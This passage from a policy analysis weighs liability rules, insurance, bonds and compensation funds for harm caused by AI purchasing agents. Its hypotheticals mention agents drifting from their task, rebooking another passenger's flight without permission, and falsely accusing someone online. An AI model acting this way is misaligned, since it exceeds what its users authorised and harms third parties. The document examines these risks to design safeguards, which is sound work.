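As with a failed ad buyer, the danger is that many losses arrive at once. A faulty update that caused the same mistake in 2,000 bookings overnight would cost €3 million. A small company can pass this risk to an insurer, cap what its agent may spend, or use the second kind of firebreak and have the agent stop before expensive purchases. If the company can do none of these, there is a good case for not letting it spend other people's money.

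The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small software firm's component into its product to agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm. The victim can still claim from either company. Operators of agent chains could copy this arrangement, with the larger company carrying the risk and charging for it.

Strict rules would still favour large platforms somewhat. A platform with ten million bookings a year can pay for mistakes from its own funds, and may stop hiring outside agents to avoid liability for their mistakes. That would reduce competition, though it would also leave one company with all the logs. *Delegation Rights* suggests that regulators could require providers of high-risk agents to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. A bond based on the value of open transactions would cost a small company that makes small purchases less than a flat fee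 would.

Weak rules don't necessarily protect small companies either, as publishers found under sequential liability.

### What insurers need to know

*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposed framework for harm caused by agents, reports that insurers have begun to sell policies for AI liability. Insurers struggle to price these policies. If a €1,500 mistake happens in one booking in 1,000, the expected cost is €1.50 per booking. If it happens in one in 100,000, the cost is 1.5 cents. An insurer that cannot tell which rate is closer will probably base its price on the higher one, set a low maximum payout or exclude the riskiest uses.

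An insurer could reduce the uncertainty by starting with a low coverage limit and requiring its customers to report every claim and near miss. Test purchases would also help. Past losses are an unreliable guide to future ones, though, because an operator can change the model behind its agent overnight. A policy could require notice of such changes, or adjust the price when one occurs.

Different insurance policies may also cover different parts of one loss. *Acting with AI* would place some harms under product liability cover, bad advice under professional liability, and harm from an agent that has drifted from its task under special AI clauses. The companies' insurers might therefore argue over who was at fault for the €2,000 booking, just as the companies would. The traveller would not have to wait for them to settle this if the assistant's insurer paid first and sought reimbursement later.

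Insurance can also make an operator careless, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. *Acting with AI* proposes tying liability to checks on whether the agent stayed within its limits. An insurer could make the operator pay the first part of each loss, and charge less if the operator can trace a random sample of its bookings back to a customer's instructions.

### People outside every contract

A firebreak protects the user because an operator has made her a promise. It does not protect the outsiders Shi and DiFranzo worry about, such as the second passenger whose flight an agent changed at someone else's request. It also does not protect a person whom an agent falsely accuses online.

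Product liability helps some outsiders, because a victim needs no contract with the manufacturer. A bystander injured because of a defect in an agent could claim under the European directive. The second passenger's rebooking cost would usually be a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, so he would have to rely on national law.

Contracts could cover part of this gap if the assistant's company promised to compensate anyone whose booking its agents changed without permission, and let that person enforce the promise. But companies have little reason to offer this to people who are not their customers. A legal duty would work better, at least for acts an operator can easily foresee, such as cancelling a ticket that includes another passenger's name.

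Some victims would still find that the responsible company was bankrupt or impossible to identify. The directive lets countries compensate them through special schemes, preferably without public money. A small charge on agents' purchases could finance a similar fund for financial losses. At 2 cents per purchase, 10 million purchases would raise €200,000, enough to cover 133 losses of €1,500. The fund would need the right to recover its payments from any responsible company that investigators later identified, because careless operators would otherwise have another reason to make themselves hard to identify.
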